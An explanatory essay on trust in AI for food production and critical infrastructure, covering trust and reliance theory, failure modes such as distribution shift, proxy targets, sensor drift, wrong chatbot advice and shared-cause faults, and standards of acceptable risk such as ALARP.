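# How far the public should trust AI in food production and other critical infrastructure before it is deployed

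## What it means to trust AI with food production

Artificial intelligence in food production is software that learns patterns from data and helps people grow, process, inspect or distribute food. Farmers use it to find weeds, and food plants use it to watch for poor cleaning and rising contamination risk. Engineers and food scientists understand only some of the ways these systems fail, and the people who eat the food have almost no way to check the systems themselves. Food also counts as critical infrastructure, a system whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. How far to trust AI in this work depends mostly on evidence of what a system can do and under which conditions.

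*Can AI Improve Food Safety?*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), a professional society, describes a hypothetical plant that makes ready-to-eat food, which customers will not cook first. Over a year, its staff have logged hundreds of swab results from around the building. A model that analyses those records flags a combination of room conditions, foot traffic and cleaning times that resembles conditions associated with *Listeria* in the past. This bacterium grows even in a refrigerator and can kill, especially the old, the newborn and people with weak immune systems. Someone has to decide whether to trust the model enough to stop the line, even though no swab has come back positive, the product meets every specification and the production schedule is full.

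Jeff Varcoe, who heads food safety at the J.M. Smucker Co., would set thresholds in advance, so that a small drift triggers extra sampling or heavier cleaning well before anyone considers a shutdown. Matt Henderson of the meat company Land O'Frost would also take targeted action and keep the line running. Martin Wiedmann, who teaches food safety at Cornell, says caution is needed because the models are not yet reliable enough to serve as early warnings on their own and are weakest on rare events, such as an equipment failure, that past data barely cover.

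Ignoring the alarm is also risky. Shawn Stevens, a food-industry lawyer, warns that a flagged risk may be enough to establish that the company knew of a danger it could have dealt with. The manager is making a judgement about the model whether they stop the line, keep it running despite an alarm, or relax on days when the model flags nothing.

### Trust and reliance

The manager's response to the alarm is a matter of reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. Trust is the willingness to depend on a system or institution for something that matters while being vulnerable to its failure. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does what people rely on it to do, under stated conditions.

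The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's (2004) review of research on how people work with automated equipment. *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because behaviour also depends on other things, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on. A manager who is short of staff may follow a model she distrusts. Another, with a supermarket waiting for its order, may overrule a model she thinks is excellent. Counting how often staff accept a model's advice therefore measures their reliance on it, but doesn't directly measure their trust.

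Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-trusted automatic controllers, rejecting them and losing much of their potential benefit. In a food plant, over-trust can let contaminated food reach the public, while under-trust can leave a working safeguard unused.

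Two further terms from the same review matter for food. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance barely changes people's confidence. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A plant's staff might have good reason to depend on a model for the slicing room but none to depend on it for a new packing line, or for the slicing room in the week after a rebuild. A single level of trust in the AI would be wrong for at least one of these situations.

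Distrust may also be distinct from low trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the field's most common trust questionnaire. Treating trust and distrust as two separate factors fitted the answers better than treating them as opposite ends of one scale. The participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about how a plant manager would respond. It does suggest that a campaign to raise trust could leave distrust unchanged, and distrust is the correct response to a system that performs badly.

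### Trusting a system to do a particular thing

"Do you trust the AI?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out what the AI is trusted to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in AI is "contractual": a person trusts a model to keep to a stated or implied contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract can cover any behaviour that someone counts on, such as accuracy, equal treatment of different groups, or privacy, and each needs its own evidence. It also includes the context in which the model is used. A model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on unusual ones, even though the task looks the same.

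On this account, people can sometimes depend on a model whose overall accuracy is poor. Suppose a model is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin, and someone discovers that it is usually right on certain kinds of case. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but people can now depend on it for those cases. Likewise, a plant might reasonably rely on a contamination model with mediocre average accuracy for a narrow task on one product, provided the plant knows which cases the model handles well and uses it only for those.

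Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a person's trust would fall if the model got worse. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the trust could turn out to be well placed. It is still unwarranted, because nothing would alert the user if the model's predictions got worse. They propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and then measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

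Trust in an AI system should rise and fall with the system's reliability, not just match it on a given day. A shopper who trusts AI-inspected chicken because of the farmhouse on the label may, by luck, have as much confidence as the inspection system deserves. But if the system became less reliable, the label would still show the farmhouse, so the shopper would remain just as confident.

The person who uses the AI and the person exposed to its mistakes are often different people. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that puts both the loan officer and the applicant at risk, in different ways. The gap is wider in food production, because the plant manager can see the alarms and order more swabs, while the person who eats the product can do neither and may never learn that a model was involved.

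People who can't judge a model's reasoning have to go by outside signs. Jacovi and colleagues call this *extrinsic* trust and say that it is trust in the evaluation, which may be an expert's opinion, records from actual use, or tests on examples with known answers. For this trust to be warranted, the model must be trustworthy and the evaluation must be one that only a trustworthy model could pass. Public trust in food AI will nearly always be of this kind, so the quality of the evaluation matters to the public as much as the quality of the model.

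Food safety already distinguishes between validation and verification. *Validation* is showing that a system or process achieves its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, or that staff are running a process as planned. For a cooking step, validation means measuring whether the chosen time and temperature kill enough bacteria in the product, while verification means reading the temperature log and checking the thermometer. A process can pass verification, with complete logs and accurate thermometers, and still fail to kill enough bacteria because the chosen temperature is too low.

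A predictive model is harder to validate than a process that kills pathogens, where one can count them before and after. Willette Crawford, a consultant who helped write US food-safety rules, says in IFT's *Beyond the AI Hype* that AI interprets signals that may accompany risk rather than detecting pathogens. Crawford also wants validation to continue for as long as the system is in use, because models drift and processing plants change.

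### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague always brings too much lunch and you get used to eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, you may be disappointed, but you cannot fairly feel betrayed, because the colleague never committed to feeding you. You could if the two of you had planned the meal together. Hawley thinks such a commitment separates trust from reliance, while Annette Baier thinks the other person's goodwill does. A shelf has neither, so on both accounts people can rely on it to hold a vase but cannot trust it.

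*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to be moved by goodwill, and others require it to be answerable for what it does. In Ryan's view, AI meets neither condition, because it has no feelings and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. A third, "rational" account treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, which Ryan thinks is only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well for fear of legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct accurately, but would be foolish to call him trustworthy. *Keep Trusting* (Zanotti et al., 2023) quotes Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, calling the group's central idea of "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense".

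Some writers hold that people can trust objects as well as other people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that climbers can trust a rope, and defines trusting an object as relying on it while putting its reliability out of mind. People trust a pavement in this sense when they walk on it without thinking about it, but someone who tests every step across muddy ground only relies on the ground. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, adds that reserving trust for agents would also restrict our ability to *distrust* machines, which is worth keeping. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting from reliance and treating trust as a property of it, roughly how little monitoring a person needs to do to rely on the system well.

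Nguyen seems right about how people behave, but that behavior is worrying in food production, where much of safety depends on continuing to question things. A climber should recheck an old rope after a hard fall, whatever its maker intended, and a plant should recheck its AI model after a recipe change. If trusting an object means no longer questioning it, a plant should place very little trust in its model.

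Ryan's argument matters because it affects who is held responsible. If the AI is what people trusted, then the AI is to blame when it fails, and the firm that built or installed it is overlooked. US law gives food manufacturers little room to shift blame this way. Bill Marler, a lawyer who sues food companies, told IFT that manufacturers are strictly liable. He has to prove that the product caused harm, and whether the company used AI makes no difference. Retailers and distributors face a looser standard, which depends on the care they took.

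Both sides can accept that a machine can be trustworthy in the limited sense that it performs as stated, and that only people and institutions can answer for it when it does not. This fits the word "contract", which Jacovi and colleagues chose partly because it implies an obligation on the developer.

### Why food counts as critical infrastructure

A bad decision at one plant can make people ill without threatening a country's food supply. The case for treating food as infrastructure rests on the size of the whole sector and on what it is connected to. According to *Food and Agriculture Sector*, from CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, the American sector has about 1.9 million farms, over 700,000 restaurants and more than 220,000 registered facilities that make, process or store food. With related industries, it provides 5.6% of gross domestic product and 10.4% of employment.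 Private owners hold nearly all of the sector, so a very large number of separate firms must each decide whether to rely on an AI system.

Farms are a small part of the food economy. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts the contribution of agriculture, food and related industries to GDP at $1.537 trillion in 2023. Farm output made up $222.3 billion of that, or about 0.8% of GDP. Most of the value is added after the harvest, in factories, shops and restaurants. FDA's *Food and Agriculture Sector and other Related Activities* credits the sector with roughly one-fifth of the nation's economic activity, nearly four times the sector's share of GDP. The agencies are presumably counting different things, and the GDP figures are safer to use because their basis is clear.

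The sector also depends on others. CISA lists water for irrigation and processing, transport for products and livestock, energy for equipment, and chemicals for fertilizer and pesticides. The FDA adds information technology. Agriculture is the largest user of the US freight system, according to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency planners. Hueth, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the agricultural supply chain*, found that the businesses that supply farms support more than 1.56 million US jobs, or 1.28% of private employment, compared with 0.88% in farming, fishing and forestry.

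Failures can spread in both directions through these links. A power cut stops refrigeration, and a fault in delivery scheduling software can leave good food to rot in a warehouse. An AI system can therefore seriously damage the food supply without misjudging whether any food is safe to eat.

### How much authority the AI has

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what happens with its output. Most uses of AI in food production fall into four levels of authority.

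At the lowest level of trust, the AI advises and a person decides what to do with its answer. Hal King, a former director of food safety at the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, told IFT that some businesses have trained AI systems on their own operating procedures and corrective actions, so that any employee can ask how to handle a problem correctly. A wrong answer does harm only if the employee acts on it, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

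A system that *detects* monitors continuously and raises alerts. In 2025 the meat company Cargill was using computer vision at its beef plant in Fort Morgan, Colorado, to measure in real time how much meat its workers were getting from each carcass. The *Listeria* model also belongs at this level, with Crawford's caveat that it finds patterns, not bacteria. Detection has more influence than it seems to, because the alarms in effect determine where staff look and where nobody does.

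The next use is *controlling equipment*, where the AI's output moves a machine and no person approves each action. John Deere's See & Spray, which farmers used in the 2025 season, detects weeds with cameras on a sprayer and opens individual nozzles over them. A farmer can set it up and inspect the field later, but can't review each spray of herbicide.

The highest level is *releasing or blocking goods*, where the AI's output determines whether food moves on towards consumers. This is already common for quality control. TOMRA Food, for example, sells fruit-sorting machines whose deep-learning software grades each piece from photographs and assigns it to an outlet. For safety, King knows of no business that lets AI output inform a final decision of the kind in the *Listeria* case, and thinks none should. Safety errors are more serious than putting a bruised apple in the wrong box, which costs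 somebody a few pence, because a contaminated lot released as safe may be in hundreds of kitchens before anyone falls ill.

### A plant to calculate with

An example with invented figures helps explain what would justify that last step.

A plant makes 10,000 lots of ready-to-eat food a year, where a lot is a quantity made and shipped as one unit. Before release, 1% of the lots, or 100, are contaminated. The plant currently holds each lot in storage and tests it, and this hold-and-test procedure misses 2% of the contaminated lots. A supplier proposes an AI system that would make the release decision instead, and says the system misses 1%.

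| | Hold-and-test (present) | AI release (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Lots a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Contaminated before release | 100 | 100 |
| Share of contaminated lots missed | 2% | 1% |
| Contaminated lots released | 2 | 1 |

A "miss" is a contaminated lot that goes out as safe. The table leaves out clean lots that either method holds back by mistake, though these waste food and money.

By these figures, the AI halves the number of contaminated lots released, from two in every 10,000 lots to one. The contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, is also unusually clear. The AI must release no more than one in every hundred contaminated lots this plant produces. But the 2% describes a procedure the plant already runs, while the 1% is so far only the supplier's claim.

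## How AI systems fail on farms, in plants and in distribution

The supplier's 1% figure could be an honest measurement and still be wrong for this plant, because it was measured on particular products, equipment and seasons, and the plant's may differ. This mismatch is the best-studied *failure mode* (way a system can go wrong) of food AI. Five others need separate treatment: a target that stands in for the real aim, false sensor readings, convincing bad advice, a single fault that reaches many sites, and deliberate attack. They differ a good deal in how soon anyone would notice them and how much food they would affect before then.

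### Conditions that differ from the training data

An image classifier learns whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, including features unrelated to plant disease. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) used PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs taken under controlled conditions. Their best model named both crop and disease correctly in 99.35% of the photographs held back for testing. On 240 pictures from online sources, such as agricultural advice services, accuracy fell to about 31%. Guessing would have scored under 3%, so the model had learned something about disease, but not enough for farmers to rely on it. The researchers thought that more data, with greater variety, would be enough to raise the score substantially.

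Ten years later they look partly right. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) compares several kinds of model on pictures of 16 crops, keeping laboratory and field photographs separate. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) pools six public collections from the US, Asia and Africa. *A100* (2026) describes a model first trained on general plant images. Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a disease's cases that a model finds with the share of its diagnoses of that disease that are right. They give every disease equal weight, however rare.

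| Study | Training pictures | Laboratory score | Score in natural conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | Laboratory only | 99% (accuracy) | 31% (accuracy) |
| Mooraj and colleagues, standard image networks | Laboratory only | 97 (F1) | 4–6 (F1) |
| Mooraj and colleagues, same networks | Laboratory and field | 97 (F1) | 70–75 (F1) |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | Laboratory only | 99 (F1) | 13 (F1) |
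| Nalwanga and colleagues | Six collections pooled | 99 (F1) | 40 (F1) |
| *A100* | Plant images in general, at first | 99.96% (accuracy) | 65% and 77% (accuracy, two sets) |

The standard networks trained only on laboratory photographs did little better in the field than random guessing, which scores about 2. Adding field photographs to the training set helped a great deal. But the pooled result is less encouraging than it looks, because Nalwanga and colleagues tested on PlantDoc, a small collection of cluttered outdoor pictures, and their pool included PlantDoc's training images. A model trained on those images alone scored 58. Adding the other five collections seems to have made the model worse on PlantDoc, so a larger dataset is a poor substitute for pictures from the place where people will use the model.

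*TinyCNN* (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse. It mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a network's answer and found that the influence shifted from the leaf to the background as accuracy fell. Laboratory backgrounds are nearly uniform, so the network had presumably never needed to learn to ignore soil or other plants.

Farmers' photographs are messier than research collections. Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, studied 1.16 million photographs that farmers had sent to FarmerChat, the advice service of the non-profit Digital Green. Nearly all came from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An automatic quality check rejected 46.8% of the photographs it judged. On a common test set, the diagnosis service then in use matched the reference diagnosis 42.6% of the time, against 73.3%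 for the best new model. The scoring counts a missing diagnosis as an error, and the existing service gave none for 36% of the photographs. When it did give a diagnosis, it matched the reference about two times in three. The reference diagnoses came mainly from a vote among AI models, so these figures mainly measure agreement with other AI models. The new models had not yet handled live queries.

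Part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task. In *Deep learning–based visual diagnosis of Huanglongbing and zinc deficiency in citrus leaves*, five experts independently classified 2,500 leaves by eye, and laboratory DNA tests agreed with the group's verdict 80.5% of the time. Agreement was 92% when the experts were unanimous and 24% when they split without a majority. A grower can therefore use disagreement among experts to decide which leaves to send to the laboratory.

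A model's stated confidence can stay high even when its accuracy falls. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a published crop-mapping model that was built on satellite-image software from NASA and IBM, then trained on about 5,000 US samples. Its mean accuracy was 0.65 at the US sites and 0.40 at the European ones. Much of the loss came from the timing of the three images the model uses from each growing season. When the dates didn't fit the local season, accuracy collapsed but confidence stayed high, and the model confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene. The team also ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. This check detected the problem in all eight of their paired comparisons.

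Someone using one of those mistimed maps would see no gaps or warnings. The mistake could go unnoticed until the harvest figures came in or somebody checked the fields. It could also affect anyone else who had downloaded the same model and farmed to a different calendar.

### A goal that stands in for the real one

A system can work exactly as its designers specified and still do damage, if they chose the wrong quantity to maximise. Yield is the obvious example. Take an invented maize field where *N* kilograms of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare give a harvest, in kilograms, of

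4,000 + 50*N* − 0.125*N*²

A system that maximises yield alone applies 200 kg of nitrogen and gets 9,000 kg of maize. If maize sells for $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $1 a kilogram, profit peaks at 180 kg of nitrogen, because beyond that point the extra maize is worth less than the nitrogen used to grow it. Suppose each kilogram of nitrogen also does $1 of harm to soil and water. The best amount is then 160 kg, which yields 8,800 kg of maize. Compared with that, the yield-maximising system uses 25% more fertiliser to grow about 2% more maize, and the extra maize is worth no more than the extra fertiliser costs.

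The farmer would see excellent harvests but might not notice the damage, because soil can take years to decline visibly and the polluted water ends up downstream on somebody else's land. Every farm using the same software with the same target would have the problem at once.

Less dramatic substitutions are already in use. Ganesh and colleagues wanted a small, cheap model to replace GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as FarmerChat's photograph check. They trained the replacement to copy GPT-4o's verdicts, and it reached an F1 of 86.9%. The check is meant to establish whether a photograph is good enough to diagnose from, but this score measures agreement with GPT-4o, which doesn't always give the same verdict twice on the same picture. The team says it has not yet measured how many usable photographs the check rejects. A model that copies GPT-4o faithfully could therefore score well and still deny a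 diagnosis to farmers who send good photographs.

The *Listeria* model in the ready-to-eat plant could go wrong in a similar way. It learns from past swab results, which cover only the places staff swabbed. It could predict those results very well and still miss *Listeria* in a drain that nobody has sampled.

### Bad sensor data accepted as true

A drifting sensor is more dangerous than a dead one because each of its readings is plausible, while a dead sensor is fairly easy to spot because it sends nothing or repeats one value. If a cold-store probe reads 2°C too low, a control system aiming for 4°C will hold the room at 6°C and log it as 4°C. Staff will see the expected temperature until someone recalibrates the probe or brings in a second thermometer. One probe usually affects one room, but the error spreads further if the false readings go into the training data for the next version of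 the model, or if a contractor has calibrated hundreds of probes against the same faulty reference.

Asaf Tzachor and colleagues, who analysed the risks of farm AI in 2022, described in The Conversation how malfunctioning sensor networks could send commands to sprayers and chemical dispensers based on erroneous data. A similar failure has occurred in aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software used no machine learning and responded to the readings as its designers had intended.

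Developers can find out in advance which inputs matter most by corrupting them one at a time. Kolluru and colleagues did this to the crop-mapping model and found that, in every region, losing the red band of the satellite image reduced performance more than losing any other band.

### Fluent but wrong advice

Language models, the software behind chatbots, write equally smooth prose whether or not the content is right. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relays a report that a farmer in eastern China, surnamed Wu, asked a chatbot how to control weeds and pests in his sesame. He sprayed the mixture it recommended, and by the next day the seedlings were dying along with the weeds. Agricultural experts said one of the chemicals is mainly used to kill broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. The details are uncertain because the story rests on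 one Taiwanese outlet, CTWANT, and the English versions disagree about the names of the chemicals.

Wu was sceptical at first, but he relaxed after nearly a year of good advice on fertiliser schedules and routine pest control, according to IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame*. His trust had poor specificity, in Lee and See's sense, because he took a good record on one kind of question as evidence of reliability on another. The chat page carried a notice that AI output might be wrong, but a farmer can't use a notice that appears beside every answer to work out which answer to doubt.

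Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, tested AI advice on crops in Bihar, India. Agricultural experts corrected the answers to farmers' questions, and the team broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as a first urea dose of 60 kg per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave 26.2% of the facts in the experts' answers. Further training on such facts raised that to 50.3%, so the improved model still left out about half. Its F1 score, which also penalises statements that don't match the experts' facts, rose less, from 37.2% to 51.8%. Today's best models may well do better.

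Omissions deserve as much attention as false statements. In Wu's case, the crucial missing fact was that the herbicide kills sesame. Fanuel, Cook Marshall and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgriRegion* that advice can be sound in one region and disastrous in another with different soil, climate or regulations. They restricted their system to material from verified local advisory services and report that it made 10–20% fewer false or misplaced statements than comparison systems. For food plants, the review *Generative and Foundation-Model Artificial Intelligence in Food Safety Analysis* describes output that looks authoritative but is chemically inconsistent or unworkable under operating conditions.

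Wu found out within a day, but a farmer who follows advice to plant at the wrong time or use too little fertiliser may just think it was a bad year. Although the harm occurs one farm at a time, a popular chatbot may give much the same wrong answer to thousands of people who ask the same question, and none of them will know about the others.

### One fault at many sites

On 10 and 11 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in about twenty years disturbed the upper atmosphere, which satellite navigation signals have to cross. It was planting season in the American Midwest, where many tractors steer themselves to within a few centimetres by combining satellite signals with corrections from fixed ground stations. The storm disrupted both the signals and the corrections. LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, told customers that its stations were sending out bad corrections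 and that machines were shifting position in the field. Some farmers stopped planting. This was not an AI failure, but an AI system that plants or sprays by satellite would have the same weakness, and so would a backup that used the same signal.

The drivers could see that something was wrong, but a delayed effect was harder to see. LandMark warned that rows from those days might not match the tractors' stored maps, so machines returning to spray or harvest months later could follow the wrong lines.

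Engineers call this a *shared-cause failure*, one fault that makes many sites or safeguards fail together. Suppose fifty plants like the ready-to-eat plant described earlier buy the same AI release system. Together they produce 5,000 contaminated lots a year, or about 96 a week, and the AI normally misses 1% of them, or roughly one a week. If a faulty update makes the system pass everything for one week, the plants release all 96 contaminated lots, nearly as many as the system would normally miss in two years. Over that year the system misses about 145 contaminated lots, or 2.9%, which is worse than the 2% missed by the hold-and-test procedure it replaced.

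Fifty different systems, each with its own bad week, would release the same number over the year. But those weeks would mostly fall at different times, so each recall would be small and the other plants could keep shops supplied. With a single system, staff at each plant see a normal week, and only someone comparing results across plants is likely to notice the pattern.

Food companies already depend heavily on the same suppliers. According to Jacobs in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*, Copeland, which makes refrigeration controls, says that about two-thirds of North American grocery stores use its products. Digital Green's FarmerChat sent photographs from all four of its main countries through the same two outside AI services, and Digital Green could not adjust either service's thresholds.

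### Deliberate interference

In late May 2021 criminals attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, with ransomware, software that locks a company's computers until it pays. JBS halted plants in the United States, Canada and Australia and had most of its operations running again within days. It also paid the attackers US$11 million. Victims soon notice ransomware because the attackers have to announce themselves to collect, but saboteurs have no reason to do so.

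On 5 November 2026 CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting the controls of industrial refrigeration. *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists possible effects including spoiled stock, fire, and harm to people who eat unsafely stored food. Staff may also be unable to see the current temperature, as with a faulty probe, but at a time the attacker chooses.

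The warning came after supermarket chains in France and other European countries had to destroy food in October after attackers reportedly set refrigeration units as high as 50°C, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). A similar incident on 1 November reportedly affected supermarkets in at least nine countries. Each incident involved one supplier's products, so these attacks were also shared-cause failures. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that the US Defense Department was treating August freezer breakdowns at shops on military bases as suspected hacking, though the public record doesn't establish a cause.

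Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe* reports that problems from the refrigeration cyberattacks often started overnight, when few staff were around. The French national blood service fared better when attackers tried to change temperature and defrost settings on equipment serving three of its sites, because monitoring alarms alerted staff in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*.

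None of the reports identifies AI as a cause of these incidents. The incidents are still relevant because an AI system that runs cold stores or sprayers has to act through similar connected equipment, and even a perfectly accurate model does not protect that equipment if somebody else can change its settings.

### Which of the 2022 scenarios have happened

Tzachor and colleagues described many of these dangers before there was much evidence about them. They grouped the risks of farm AI under poor data, narrow aims combined with unequal access, and large-scale deployment. In their most alarming scenario, the same algorithms manage irrigation, fertiliser and inspection for a monoculture, a single plant variety grown over a very large area. One model error or a set of badly calibrated sensors could then over-fertilise the whole area and cause large-scale crop failure. They also feared an agricultural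 "flash crash", in which automated systems trigger one another faster than people can step in.

| Scenario | Nearest real event by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in farm data lead to poor advice | FarmerChat's diagnosis service had no answer for crops outside its list of 81 | Observed |
| Ransomware stops food companies | JBS, 2021 | Observed before the analysis appeared |
| Attackers tamper with working equipment | European supermarket refrigeration, 2026 | Observed in shops; hypothetical for farm robots and sprayers |
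| AI raises yields at the cost of soil and water | Similar damage from earlier farm technology | Hypothetical for AI |
| One model error ruins crops across a region | Wu's 25 acres of sesame | Hypothetical at that scale |
| Interacting machines cause a flash crash | Flash crashes in other fields | Hypothetical in food |

The scenarios that have already happened mostly required only patchy data or ordinary connected equipment. Those that haven't happened require AI to directly control large areas or many machines, and probably few farms have given a single model that much authority yet. The lack of such failures so far is therefore weak evidence that they are unlikely.

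### Unknown rates and unlisted failures

All these failures can happen, but nobody knows how often most of them do. Wu's sesame loss could be one case in a hundred or one in a million, because nobody knows how many farmers have followed a chatbot's advice. Measuring the failure rates is laborious but straightforward. It requires counting a system's decisions and checking a fair sample of them against the truth, on the crops and in the seasons where people will use the system.

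Counting doesn't work for a failure that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to look for. Testing a model on odd inputs helps somewhat. *Vision normalizing flows for the probability-informed detection of banana diseases* describes a model trained to recognise pictures that don't show bananas, which it did almost perfectly. The paper cautions that this result doesn't carry over to banana diseases absent from the training set, or to stress that merely looks like disease. A new disease that resembles an old one is much harder to reject than a picture without bananas, and failing to reject it is much more likely to lose a farmer the crop.

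Monitoring outcomes, whatever their cause, provides better evidence. The French blood service's alarms responded to temperature, so they would have worked just as well for a broken compressor. A food plant could similarly test a random sample of the lots its AI releases, which could expose any fault that leaves bacteria in the food, including one that nobody has listed. The sample would need to be large. If the AI in the example plant failed completely and released all 100 contaminated lots among its 10,000, a perfect test on 100 random lots would still have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no contamination.

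## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Even if the plant's own count confirmed that the AI misses only 1% of contaminated lots, the manager would still have to decide whether that is good enough, and no measurement can settle that. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people, strictly speaking, accept options that carry risks rather than the risks themselves, and that they do so because they prefer those options to the alternatives. A 1% miss rate looks good if the alternative is a test that misses 2%, but it would look negligent if a cheap extra check could catch half of the missed lots.

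Deciding whether an AI system is "safe enough" requires a standard for acceptable risk. People who set one usually compare the system with present practice, reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, weigh benefits against expected harm, or take precautions against the worst outcome.

### No worse than present practice

The easiest target to state is that the AI must do no more harm than whatever it replaces. The example plant's hold-and-test procedure releases two contaminated lots in every 10,000, so the AI may release at most two. The public already lives with that risk, and rejecting a system that lowers it means more people fall ill.

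People can live with a risk they don't accept, though. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and that accident statistics would reveal it. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the existing risks were too high. They weren't a representative sample of the public, but their answers count against Starr's assumption. A defender of the present-practice rule can reply that it sets a minimum standard, which tightens over time. Once the AI has brought releases down to one lot in 10,000, its successor has to match that rate.

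A weak baseline makes the rule too easy to pass. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, where they forecast the start of the rains in different parts of India. Forecasters often score a model against the historical record of start dates. In one region, if the rains have not begun by 26 June, the chance that they will start in the following week is 9% based on that record. It is 42% once the calculation accounts for the wait so far, which farmers there already know about. A model could easily beat the first figure and still give farmers worse information than they already had. Similarly, a food plant should compare the AI with what its staff actually do, including any extra swabs they take after a bad night's cleaning.

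### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more than matching past levels of risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

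The ALARP standard, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", can require a safety measure that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose each contaminated lot that leaves a plant does $400,000 of harm on average, and an extra check would stop one such lot every two years. The check would then prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year. If it cost $300,000 a year, it would fail the cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it cost $5 million a year, or 25 times the benefit, the plant could reasonably refuse.

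The ALARP principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", keeps pressure on companies to improve a system even after it outperforms the one it replaced. But the company that weighs the cost of a further check against its benefit usually pays for that check, and there is no fixed threshold for when a cost is "grossly" disproportionate. With AI, the comparison may also be impossible, because nobody knows how far another sensor or more retraining would lower the miss rate. British law partly addresses this by making the employer prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, so a supplier who can't say what an extra safeguard would achieve has not shown that it costs too much. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also sets an outer limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as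 normally intolerable when it is imposed on a member of the public.

### Benefits weighed against expected harm

Another approach is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the benefits. It is the only one of the four that routinely includes the people who would be hurt by rejecting the new system as well as those who would be hurt by using it.

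Starr concluded from accident statistics that society already accepts more risk in return for more benefit. He estimated that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. Fischhoff and colleagues found little relation between the risks and benefits that their participants saw in existing technologies. But when the participants adjusted each risk to a level they could accept, they allowed more risk where the benefit was larger. People seem willing to accept more risk for more benefit, but don't think society has balanced the two well so far.

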